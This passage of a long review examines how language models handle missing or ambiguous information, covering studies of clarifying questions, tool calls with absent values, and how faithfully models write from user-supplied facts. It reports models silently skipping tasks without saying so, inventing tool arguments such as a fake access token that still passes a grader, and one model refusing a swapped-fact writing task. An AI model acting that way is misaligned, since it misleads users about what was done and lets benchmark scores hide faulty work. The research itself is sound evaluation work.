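| GLM 5.1 | 85.5% | 37.0% | 62.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.0% | 3.5% | 42.5% |
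| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 17.0% | 74.5% |

Most general-purpose models asked for a missing value far more often than they refused when a tool was absent. Qwen3-8B, for example, asked how much fuel to add when a user said to fill up the car. In a similar conversation without the refuelling tool, it skipped that step without saying so and started the engine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking resembles ordinary conversation, while refusing goes against training that rewards tool calls. So a model that asks good questions before acting may still fail to mention that it can't do part of the job.

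By contrast, GPT-5.4, a version from March 2026, asked less than half as often as the older GPT-5. This may be partly because the program counted replies containing both a refusal and a question as refusals, so "I can't do that without the amount. How much would you like?" might not count as asking. On a second benchmark, with 36 tasks in which a simulated user withheld information until asked, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro all asked every time. How often a model asks seems to depend a good deal on the test.

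The rates in the table are also somewhat inflated, because a question at any point in the conversation counts. When Zhao and colleagues counted only questions asked in the turn where the value was missing, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 84% to 66%.

The last column of the table shows that models can pass this benchmark without asking for the missing value. xLAM-2-70b, a model trained specifically for tool use, had the highest pass rate but hardly ever asked. In at least 66% of the conversations with a missing value, it passed without asking. This is possible because the user supplies the value in the next message whether or not the model asked for it, and the grader skips the turn where the model should have asked. In one example, a model filled in a made-up access token, "my_token", and still passed because the final state was correct. These pass rates also can't show how much a user's answer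 helps, since every model receives the answer anyway.

A tool call with invented values does lasting damage when it succeeds and changes something, as with the Apple entry. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the made-up token left no trace that the grader could detect. Someone choosing a model by pass rate alone could easily pick one that routinely invents values, and discover this only when an invented value takes effect.

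Zhao and colleagues also tried stopping suspicious calls, including those with a value that the user hadn't given. In one version, a program withdrew the first such call in a conversation and told the model to reply without using a tool. GPT-5.4's pass rate on conversations with missing values fell by 30 points. In the other version, the program stepped in only at the turn where a call was wrong and replaced the call with a fixed message saying that the model couldn't proceed yet. The pass rate rose by 10.5 points, but this version relied on the benchmark's record of which turn lacked information, which a real assistant wouldn't have. Whether holding back helps therefore depends on timing, and doing it at the wrong moment can do considerable harm.

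### How far this applies to prose

A tool's schema lists the facts the model needs. A request for Pettifer's biography has no such list, so the model has to decide whether her university, awards or email address belong in the text before it can notice that they are missing. The When2Call items are also simpler, because each has one missing value and the request for the biography lacked six. Models may well be worse at finding gaps in a writing task than these results suggest.

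Models are probably less likely to invent details in prose, however, because a biography can leave out the year of qualification, while a tool call needs a value for every required argument. In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in prose but always did when a form required one. The 95% that Llama 3.1 70B reached on When2Call is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would invent a given detail in a biography.

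A user can make a writing task more like a tool call by listing the facts the text must contain. Lauritsen and Westermann did roughly this with their legal documents, and GPT-4o rarely failed to ask about a missing one. But a list helps only with the facts on it, so a check for empty fields would not have caught the "numerous awards" in Mishra and Nouri's sample biography.

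## Ambiguous questions about public facts

When an assistant asks what time a meeting starts, the user can supply the missing fact, but a user who asks about a public fact can only clarify which one they want. Suppose a user asks a model, "Where is the City-County Building?" Pittsburgh, Indianapolis, Knoxville and Salt Lake City each have one, and several other American cities have a building with the same or a similar name. The user can say they mean the one in Pittsburgh, but they don't know its address, 414 Grant Street, so the model has to recall it or search for it.

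### Two kinds of error

If the model replies "200 East Washington Street", it has given the correct address of the Indianapolis building to someone who wanted the one in Pittsburgh. This is a wrong-reading error, meaning the model answered a question the user did not intend. If it replies "210 Grant Street, Pittsburgh", it has interpreted the question as intended but given a false address, which is a false-answer error.

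Under the definition used here, a false-answer error is a hallucination, but a wrong-reading error usually isn't, because the address is real and the training text supports it. A wrong-reading error can still mislead. A user in Pittsburgh will see the mistake at once if the model mentions Indianapolis, but may look for East Washington Street in the wrong city if the model gives only the street.

A clarifying question helps the model pick the building the user means, but it doesn't make the model's memory of that building's address more accurate. Let r be the chance that the model picks the intended building, and let h again be the error rate of claims from its memory. The user gets the right address with probability r(1 − h). With invented values of r = 0.25 and h = 0.2, this probability is 0.2. Asking "Which city?" raises r to about 1 and the probability to about 0.8. With or without the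 question, 20% of the model's answers give a false address for the building it picked.

In practice, h probably varies between buildings. A model that guesses which building the user means will tend to pick one that appears often in its training text, and it is more likely to know that building's address. If it asks and the user names a more obscure building, it may be more likely to give a false address. Asking could then increase hallucination slightly, though it is still better to ask.

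Asking a clarifying question reduces the number of false statements when the model would otherwise have listed every possibility. If each address recalled from memory has a probability h = 0.2 of being false, listing eight addresses gives 1.6 expected false ones, while asking for the city and giving one address gives 0.2. The reduction comes from making fewer claims from memory, since the model's recall is no more accurate.

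### Clarification with GPT-3

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) ran an early test of asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous, using versions of GPT-3. They made ambiguous versions of 200 trivia questions, for example by replacing a name with a pronoun. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?"

Their procedure first showed GPT-3 a few questions labelled as ambiguous or not, followed by a new one. The probability GPT-3 gave the label "True" measured how ambiguous the new question was. If it was ambiguous enough, another prompt had GPT-3 generate a clarifying question. A language model simulating the user then replied. Unlike GPT-3, it had the original question, so it could say that "she" was Judi Dench. Finally, GPT-3 answered with the whole exchange in its prompt.

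This raised accuracy from 34.25% to 54.75% on the full set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Accuracy on the unambiguous half hardly changed, so accuracy on the ambiguous half must have risen by about 41 percentage points. Telling GPT-3 to ask for clarification when a question was unclear gave an accuracy of only 37.5%, because it rarely asked. Making it ask every time gave 53.5%, but many of its clarifying questions were unnecessary.

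Even so, about 45% of the final answers were wrong. Poor clarifying questions explain some of these errors, since only 84% of a sample of 100 were correct. But Kuhn and colleagues also found that clarification raised accuracy on ambiguous questions almost to the level of unambiguous ones, as one would expect if asking removes errors caused by misreading the question but not errors of fact. Even after the user clarified that the question was about Judi Dench, GPT-3 could still give the wrong birthplace.

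Much of the gain comes from how the researchers made the questions ambiguous. Nobody can guess who "she" is without context, but a guess about the City-County Building has a reasonable chance of being right. The benefit is probably smaller for ordinary ambiguous questions.

### Judging a question by what follows it

Models rarely ask clarifying questions, even though asking seems to help this much. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this was because of how developers collect human ratings. A rater usually sees the conversation so far and ranks several possible next replies. Suppose the choice is between "414 Grant Street" and "Which city do you mean?" A rater who is thinking of Pittsburgh gets what they want immediately from the address but not from the question. A rater with no city in mind may still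 prefer the address because it looks complete.

Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation on real raters, but chatbots' behaviour fits it. When the researchers asked who the highest-paid football player was, GPT-4 named soccer players and Gemini named an American football quarterback, both without asking which sport the researchers meant.

Their alternative is to judge a clarifying question only after the user has replied and the model has answered. It works as follows:

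1. Take a question that has several accepted answers, and treat each answer as the one that a different simulated user expects.
2. Have the model generate six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Put each clarifying question to every simulated user, and have the model answer after each reply.
4. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected, and score the direct answer by the share it satisfies.
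5. Train the model to make the higher-scoring response more probable. If a question and a direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

Four users might ask the same question about a building's address, one meaning the building in Pittsburgh and the others those in Indianapolis, Knoxville and Salt Lake City. Answering "414 Grant Street" satisfies one of them and scores 25%. If the model knows three of the four addresses, asking "Which city do you mean?" scores 75% and becomes the preferred response, even if a rater who saw only one turn would have chosen the address.

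However, if the model can correctly give only the Pittsburgh address, both responses score 25%, and the training prefers the direct answer when scores tie. The training therefore favours clarifying questions only when the model can use the reply. This avoids wasting the user's time, but it also trains a model that has learned few of the relevant facts to guess. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that "I don't know" was not an option.

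The test used 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of expected answers the model gave with the share of its answers that were right. For the middle column, a separate model trained on ordinary single-turn ratings chose between the clarifying questions.

| Base model | Answers directly | Always asks, trained on single-turn ratings | Always asks, trained on later outcomes |
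|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging clarifying questions by later outcomes added 4.4 to 5.6 points, but more than half of the total improvement came from asking at all. Models that could choose whether to ask did so for roughly 60% of the questions they were given and scored lower, between 24.3 and 29.1.

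Scores also rose on questions with only one accepted answer, from 31.2 to 42.9 for Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. Their printed examples suggest instead that the gain came from hints in the simulated user's replies. GPT-4 played the user and knew the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but hints remained. In one example, the question was when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out. The model asked whether the user meant a film from 2013 or one from 2022, and the simulated user chose 2013. The model then gave the correct date, 7 August 2013, whereas a version trained to answer directly had said 26 March 2010. A real user who needs to ask for the release date may not know the year.

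In another example, the model asked a good clarifying question but still gave a false answer. The user asked how many Starbucks shops there were in the world, and the model asked for which date. Its figures for 2016 and 2018 matched the reference answers, but for 2004 it said 6,000, while the reference answer was 4,962.

The scoring can also mark correct answers wrong. Asked when Queen Anne became queen of England, the model correctly answered 8 March 1702, but the reference answer was 1 May 1707, when England and Scotland united. The low scores in the table therefore overstate how often the models gave false answers, though it is hard to say by how much.

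### Scoring whole conversations

The City-County Building example comes from RegretBench, a benchmark that Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One More Turn, Less Regret*. Each of its questions has several possible readings, and a simulated user has one of them in mind. The model can ask up to five questions before it answers. Its reward for the conversation is:

R = U − C − P

U is 1 if the model settles on the intended reading and 0 if it doesn't. C is a deduction for the interaction, and it grows with the amount of text the model generates. P is the sum of the penalties, such as those for asking a question that doesn't help separate the readings or for never committing to an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.84 for U, 0.14 for C and 0.04 for P, so its average reward was 0.66.

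Regret is the difference between a model's reward and that of a reference planner, a program that chooses among the useful questions for each item. Normalised regret divides this difference by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. It is 0 if the model did as well as the planner and 1 if it did no better than the best immediate answer.

| Model | Found the intended reading | Average number of questions | Reward | Normalised regret |
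|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75% | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.002 | 0.27 | 1.02 |

K2-V2 almost never asked questions and found the intended reading in 39% of conversations. The other models in the table found it in at least 74%. This suggests that their questions helped a good deal, although differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

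Llama 4 Scout found the intended reading about as often as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions. Judging by its normalised regret, it seems to have barely improved on an immediate answer. This result depends heavily on how much Ta and colleagues penalised interaction, since someone about to drive to the building would happily answer one more question to get the right city.

Less helpful simulated users made the conversations longer. When the user sometimes gave contradictory replies, Llama 4 Maverick asked an average of 2.5 questions, up from 1.6, but its success rate stayed at about 77%.

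None of these success rates measures factual accuracy. In the sample conversation about the City-County Building, the model asks which city the user means, and the user says Salt Lake City. The model then correctly identifies the building as the Salt Lake City and County Building but doesn't give its location, 451 Washington Square. The benchmark's definition would seem to count this as a success.

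Ta and colleagues also removed obscure trivia, such as the population of the small town of Rejowiec, and kept questions such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" This filter suits a test of clarification, because a user's wording should show that a question is ambiguous. But if Kalai and colleagues are right about rare facts, models will state falsehoods most often about the kind of trivia that the filter removed. RegretBench therefore provides a lot of evidence about wrong-reading errors but very little about false answers.

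### Disagreement between models

A model also needs some way to recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *CLAIM* (2026), Yang, Zhao and Dou used disagreement between models as the signal. They put each question to five different models, grouped the answers by meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups:

E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all five models agree, E is 0. If one disagrees, E is about 0.50, just above the 0.45 that Yang and colleagues chose as the threshold for suggesting a clarifying question.

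Suppose two of the five models give the Pittsburgh address, and the other three give addresses in Indianapolis, Knoxville and Salt Lake City. E is then 1.33. If the user says "Pittsburgh" and all five models give the same address, E falls to 0. Yang and colleagues generated three clarifying questions for each ambiguous request, simulated the user's replies, and kept the question that lowered E the most. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 examples built this way. It can decide whether to ask a question without running the other five models.

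Disagreement can come from ignorance as well as ambiguity. If the user asks for the address of the Pittsburgh building and the five models generate five different false ones, E is 1.61, higher than in the ambiguous case, but asking the user a question will not help. If all five make the same mistake, E is 0. Yang and colleagues partly guard against mistaking ignorance for ambiguity by having another model judge whether the question itself lacks information. The two signals conflicted on 52% of the training examples, and a further model decided between them.

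On CLAMBER, a benchmark in which half of the questions need clarification, the trained model decided correctly whether to ask 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the original Llama model and 50% for random guessing. It also asked about the right missing detail 64% of the time, compared with 33% for the original. Human judges preferred its responses to those of most of the other models. But Yang and colleagues scored only the decision to ask and the quality of the question, not whether users ended up with true answers, so their results cannot show a reduction in hallucination.

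### When narrowing the question helps a search

Once it is clear that the user means Pittsburgh, the most direct way to fill a gap in the model's memory is to look up the address. But a model sometimes has to ask the user before searching. A search for "City-County Building address" returns several buildings, and if the model picks the one in Indianapolis, better search results will only increase its confidence in the wrong address. Asking the user which city they mean lets the model include it in the search.

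Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested searching and asking separately in *InteractComp*. They wrote 210 questions, each describing an obscure answer using only features it shares with something better known. One describes hornussen, a Swiss team sport, in terms that also fit baseball. The simulated user knows further details, for example that the players hit a puck, but can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

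GPT-5 answered 7.6% of these questions correctly from memory and 9.5% when it could search, so search helped little when the model didn't know what to look for. It answered 25.2% correctly when it could ask clarifying questions but not search, and 67.9% when it could search and had all the hidden details from the start.

The contrast is partly due to the design. Deng and colleagues checked by hand that an ordinary web search would not settle any of the questions, and they rewrote any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking for clarification. Most ambiguous questions are easier. For example, a search for the City-County Building would at least show that several buildings have that name.

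With both tools, GPT-5 answered only 13.7% of the questions correctly, fewer than when it could only ask. Deng and colleagues attribute most of its failures to overconfidence, because it often answered after asking little or nothing. On a subset of 50 questions, GPT-5 reached at most 20% when it chose how much to ask, but 40% when the researchers made it ask many more questions before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, from 8% to 18%, so the benefit of asking more depends on how good the questions are.

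In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied longer searches with newer models. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions that take several steps to answer, with 463 ambiguities among those steps. In one example, the model has to find an award-winning game by the Chinese studio Pathea, then the game it is a sequel to, then that game's publisher, and so on. Two of Pathea's games have won awards. If the model picks the wrong one, it can do every later step correctly and still reach a false answer, and nothing along the way will reveal the mistake. If it asks, the simulated user tells it which award the game won, and a search for that award finds the right game.

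This is the clearest case in which a clarifying question can prevent a false statement about a public fact. The model would have answered wrongly because it misread an early step, so correcting that misreading also corrects the answer.

Nine models got 93.4% of ambiguous steps right when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed after no more than three searches, and 51.9% when they searched more than three times without asking. The models chose when to ask, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, and difficult steps may have led to more searching. But every model did much better when it asked after searching, and difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points.

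A clarifying question can also correct a user's mistake. One DiscoBench item refers to a country known as the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname that Tao and colleagues made up, so no search can find it. When the model asks about it, the user admits to misremembering and says "Land of Windmills", which identifies the country as the Netherlands.

On the same benchmark, asking the user achieved little without search. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, the most accurate model in the main test, answered 43.1% of the full questions correctly when it could both search and ask, and 2.4% when it could only ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 40.8% to 19.9%. When Tao and colleagues instead removed the ambiguities and left search available, Gemini's accuracy rose to 81.0%, so it still got about one question in five wrong with nothing left to clarify.

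## Whether models keep to the facts users give them

Even if clarifying questions get every missing fact from a user, the model still has to write from the answers. It may leave some facts out, change them or add others, such as the "numerous awards" in Mishra and Nouri's sample biography of John. Some answers may also be wrong or contradict what the model learned in training.

### Writing from a list of facts

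He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, measured how often models omit supplied facts or add new ones. They gave each model a list of short factual statements and an instruction, such as to write a biography, then checked the text against the list. A model is in a similar position after a user answers its questions, although users' answers can contradict or repeat each other, and the listed statements did not.

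The benchmark has about 1,200 items in eight tasks. The model must not add statements of its own in any task. In six tasks it must use every statement it is given, and in the other two, which start from longer documents, it may choose the relevant ones.

For the scoring, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, split each text into separate claims and checked whether each claim meant the same as a statement on the list. It also checked whether each statement on the list appeared in the text. Two scores follow:

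precision = supported claims in the text / all claims in the text

recall = supplied facts that appear in the text / all supplied facts

Suppose Joan Pettifer gives a model five facts: she is a senior hospital pharmacist, works at Northgate Hospital, specialises in cancer medicines, studied at Cardiff University and qualified in 2006. The model then writes a paragraph containing eight claims.

| Claim in the paragraph | On the list? | Hallucination as defined here? |
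|---|---|---|
| Pettifer is a senior hospital pharmacist | Yes | No |
| She works at Northgate Hospital | Yes | No |
| She specialises in cancer medicines | Yes | No |
| She studied at Cardiff University | Yes | No |
| She qualified in 2009 | No, the list says 2006 | Yes |
| She graduated with first-class honours | No | Yes |
| She has won several awards | No | Yes |
| Pharmacists in Britain register with the General Pharmaceutical Council | No | No |

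Four of the eight claims are on the list, so precision is 50%. Four of the five supplied facts appear, so recall is 80%. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is about 62%. The wrong year lowers both precision and recall because it adds an unsupported claim and omits the correct year.

The sentence about the regulator also lowers precision, even though it is true. Precision is more reliable for claims about Pettifer herself, because her answers are the model's only source on her career. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by recording separately whether each claim came from the supplied text and whether it is correct. That scheme would class the wrong year as a misreading, the honours and awards as hallucinations, and the sentence about the regulator as correct recall.

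The table gives the main results from He and colleagues. PIC-LM is a model they trained themselves.

| Model | F1, every fact required | Texts with no additions or omissions | Precision, selection allowed | Texts with no additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 3.7% | 73.6 | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.5 | 13.1% | 74.3 | 49.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4 | 16.3% | 86.2 | 65.2% |
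| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 27.9% | 90.2 | 67.7% |
| PIC-LM 8B | 91.0 | 28.0% | 93.3 | 52.9% |

He and colleagues conclude from the second column of figures that even the best models hallucinate in over 70% of texts. This conclusion is too strong, because a text also fails this test if it only omits a supplied fact, which is not a hallucination. In the two tasks where only additions counted against the model, GPT-4o added something in about 32% of texts.

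Length also makes a flawless text less likely. GPT-4o produced one for 47% of simple explanations, which had 12.5 supplied facts on average, but for only 8% of the biographies that had about 50. Some of those failures may be the checker's errors. If it misjudges 1% of claims at random, a perfect biography with 50 facts needs 100 correct judgements (50 in each direction) to pass, which happens only 37% of the time. The average scores are therefore more informative than the share of perfect texts, and for GPT-4o they suggest that about one claim in ten had no support in the list.

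### Training a model to leave things out

To make PIC-LM, He and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in their comparison. They first trained it on texts that closely matched their lists of facts, which raised its F1 score from 69.1 to 81.9.

He and colleagues then randomly deleted some facts from each example's list and had the model write a new text from the shorter list. The original text is the better response to the full list, but the new text is better for the shorter list because the original contains facts that the shorter list doesn't support. For each example, they trained the model to prefer the better text for one of the two lists, favouring the full list when the new text answered the instruction much less well than the original.

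If the deleted fact were Pettifer's university, a biography naming Cardiff would become the worse response, even though she did study there. The model therefore learns to leave out facts it has not been given, which did not happen in John's biography.

This second stage raised F1 to 91.0, level with GPT-4o. A separate model rated how well the texts followed their instructions at 3.92 out of 5, slightly above the original Llama's 3.75. A text made by joining the facts together scored only 2.01, so the model had not simply learned to copy out the list. However, in the tasks that allowed selection, the share of texts with no additions fell from 57.8% after the first stage to 52.9% after the second.

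### Newer models

Models from 2026 still add unsupported claims when they write from supplied text. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) asked six models to explain teams' decisions in Formula 1 races using only the data provided, such as tyre changes, pit stops and the gaps between cars. Because the data determine which facts matter to each decision, Santillana could measure recall as well as precision. The table shows the results in English.

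| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Between 10% and 18% of the claims contradicted the data or had no support in it. In one explanation, GPT-5.4 mini wrote that a driver had tried and failed to gain a place by stopping later, but the data showed that the attempt had worked.

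The low recall is harder to interpret because the standard prompt had no instruction to state every relevant fact, so a short explanation could be reasonable. But when Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, while precision stayed the same or rose slightly. It isn't clear why recall fell, but the result suggests that telling a model to use all of a user's answers may not be enough to make it do so.

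A biography probably resembles a summary of a whole race more than an explanation of one pit stop. On race summaries, DeepSeek's precision was only 0.49, because it added many narrative claims that the data could not confirm. Precision also depends on how the researcher extracts the claims. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.82 when a language model extracted them, but started from 0.64 in an experiment that used a simpler pattern-matching program. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates, and comparing these rates with GPT-4o's scores on the earlier benchmark would mean little.

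A model is particularly at risk of inventing facts when the user's text leaves out details that readers expect. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) describes an automated system for rewriting résumés and preparing interviews. To protect privacy, the researchers used résumés without names or contact details, and the system invented them. If a user declines to give her email address, a model that writes her résumé may likewise invent one. The researchers also warn that an invented certification can carry over into the interview questions, so an interviewer may ask a candidate about experience they never claimed to have.

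### When an answer contradicts the model's memory

Mishra and Nouri claimed that users can get around the knowledge cutoff by supplying newer facts. This works only if the model uses the new fact instead of the old one it learned in training. If Pettifer reports that she has just become chief pharmacist, there is probably no conflict, because the model learned nothing about her. A conflict is more likely if a user reports a famous executive's new job title or a recent change to the rules for registering pharmacists.

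*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether a model follows the text it is given or what it learned in training when the two conflict. The experiment used 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, each paired with a sentence that gave a wrong answer. Although these sentences were deliberately false, they resemble a true update in that they contradict what the model learned.

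In one condition, the model received the sentence with the question. In another, it first answered from memory and then received a message that a new source disagreed. Separately, on 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models which source to trust. The table shows how often each model adopted the answer in the supplied sentence.

| Model | Sentence came with the question | Sentence came after the model had answered | Same, best-known third of subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
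|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

Models nearly always followed the sentence when it came first. Once they had given an answer, they kept it more often, especially when the subject was well known. This is good evidence for collecting updates before the model writes anything, as asking first does. DeepSeek's low figures in the middle columns are partly due to hedging, since about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer.

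The models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly without help, so in many cases they had no correct answer to abandon. This seems to matter little for GPT-5.5. In another version, a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the new sentence. GPT-5.5 adopted the new answer 98% of the time, whether or not its earlier answer had been right. Llama adopted it 83% of the time when its earlier answer had been wrong, but only 57% of the time when it had been right.

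Instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely only on the supplied document, all five adopted its answer every time. An assistant that writes from a user's answers could be given the same instruction. When Jeripity Venkata instead warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly ignored the document's answer, while DeepSeek and Llama still adopted it at least half the time.

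The test's questions were mostly about stable facts, such as a book's author, whereas updates after a model's knowledge cutoff concern facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, summarises a 2024 experiment by Marjanovic and colleagues on changeable facts. The more changeable a fact was, the less easily supplied text persuaded the models, and changeability predicted this better than the fact's popularity did. If current models behave the same way, the high rates in the first column are too optimistic for new job titles and rule changes. However, the models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may accept updates more readily.

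Keeping to an update throughout a long text is also harder than giving it in a short answer. One of He and colleagues' tasks replaced the subject of a biography with another famous person, so that the list of facts given to the model credited Oscar Wilde with Erwin Schrödinger's work on quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's F1 score was 94.0 with the real subjects and 74.6 with the swapped ones. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.5 to 23.7, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 93.1 to 1.0 because it consistently refused to write content it identified as false. These scores exaggerate the difficulty of an ordinary update such as a promotion, which is far more believable than the claim that Wilde was a physicist. But a biography that gives an executive's new title in its first sentence could still describe the duties of the old job further down, and a test with one-line answers cannot detect that.

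### Updates that nobody in the conversation knows

If Pettifer has read about a recent change to the registration rules and tells the model before it writes, it will probably use what she says. Mishra and Nouri's claim is broadly right in this case.

If the rules have changed and the user hasn't heard, no question to her can reveal the change, and asking might do harm. If the model asks whether the rules are still the same, she may say yes, and the prompt will contain an outdated statement that matches the model's outdated memory.

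The same limit applies to some facts about other people. A user writing to a company may name a chief executive who resigned that morning. Asking first makes the user responsible for having current facts, which helps only when the user is better informed than the model.

### When the user's answer is wrong

A text can match everything the user said and still be false. Suppose Pettifer qualified in 2005 but misremembers it as 2006. A biography that gives 2006 would pass the test used by He and colleagues, because that year is on the list.

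*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) formally distinguishes faithfulness from factual correctness. A text is unfaithful if it contains any claim that the supplied source doesn't support. It is factually incorrect if it contains any claim that contradicts the source or is untrue. By these definitions, the year 2006 is faithful because the source supports it, but factually incorrect because it is untrue.

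The wrong year is a hallucination by the definition used here, since the model presents a false statement as fact. But the error came from Pettifer, so a model that keeps more closely to her answers will repeat it more often.

Keeping to the given facts does improve accuracy when those facts are checked first. In a test by He and colleagues, models were asked to name people in a given occupation who were born in a given place. Llama 3.3 70B drafted an answer, checked each claim in it and passed on only the claims it judged true. When the original Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answer from these claims, 65.9% of its statements were true, compared with 86.0% when PIC-LM wrote it.

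In a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Omar, Sorin and colleagues measured how models handle false details from users. Physicians designed 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented medical detail, such as a made-up disease, symptom or test, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, an announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai. The researchers gave the cases to six models, first without guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

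The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or otherwise treated it as real. A response passed if it expressed uncertainty, questioned the detail or left it out. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), the models hallucinated in 50 to 83% of cases without the caution. The caution lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o's rate fell further, from 53% to 23%. Making the models' word choices less random had no real effect.

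Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said the caution cut errors "nearly in half". The average error rate fell by only a third, though GPT-4o's fell by more than half. Even with the caution, the models accepted an invented detail in more than four cases out of ten.

The models often went beyond repeating the detail and explained conditions that do not exist. One false answer from a user can therefore lead a model to make several new false statements, which is worse than a biography with one wrong year. The count does not distinguish a passing mention of a fictitious test from a recommendation to act on it. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) address that weakness in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, which tests five models on 100 orthodontic questions. They named something that does not exist in 45 of the questions and graded the resulting errors by how much harm a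 clinician could do by acting on them.

Models also accept false details in real medical documents. For a study published in February 2026, Omar's group added one fabricated recommendation to genuine hospital discharge notes. In an example from Mount Sinai's announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Klang argued that a claim's wording affects these models more than its correctness. The announcement describes nine models and more than a million prompts, while Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, gives 20 models and over three million queries for the same study. Dennstädt's main finding is that models trust doctors more than social media, which fits Klang's explanation.

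These experiments concern public facts. A model can in principle recognise that a disease does not exist, so a caution can prompt it to check. But it has nothing to check Pettifer's year of qualification against, so a caution would at most make it add a needless "reportedly". If she gave the wrong year, the model could catch the mistake only if it conflicted with another of her answers, such as that she started work as a qualified pharmacist in 2005.

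A clarifying question can sometimes correct a false answer, as with the "Land of Hajimi" in Tao and colleagues' benchmark. But the model has to detect a possible mistake before it can ask about it, and Omar and colleagues' results suggest that it often won't.

Making a model less likely to accept users' claims can also make it reject true updates. The warning in Jeripity Venkata's experiment cut GPT-5.5's use of the supplied sentence to 6%. That was the right result there because every sentence was false, but the same warning could make the model reject a real change to the registration rules. A blanket instruction to trust or distrust the user is therefore a poor solution. The model should accept Pettifer's new job title, which only she can supply, but look up the new registration rule before stating it as fact.

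## Asking first compared with one complete prompt

Under the rough count of false statements given earlier, a fact helps equally whether the user gives it in answer to a question or includes it in a full prompt. In practice, asking first can be less effective than a full prompt. The model may not ask for something it needs, or it may use the facts less well because they arrive over several messages. Researchers have measured both problems, but they scored whole answers for correctness or quality and did not count fabricated details. These scores are only indirect evidence about hallucination, since a wrong answer may come from bad arithmetic rather than an invented fact.

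### Failing to ask for the missing fact

In *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) tested how well models ask for a fact they lack. They took trivia questions that require several facts from Wikipedia and deleted one of them. One question was when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. The model could read that the composer was Terry Riley, but not that Riley was born on June 24, 1935.

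The model then asked one question. A second, smaller model chose its reply from a list of about 40 facts, mostly irrelevant, picking the one that seemed to answer the question best. A third model, also small, answered the trivia question using the original facts and the reply. Toles and colleagues preferred a small model for this last step because larger ones have memorised much of Wikipedia and can often answer without the missing fact.

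The table gives results for 400 trivia questions. The F1 score measures how much the words in the final answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

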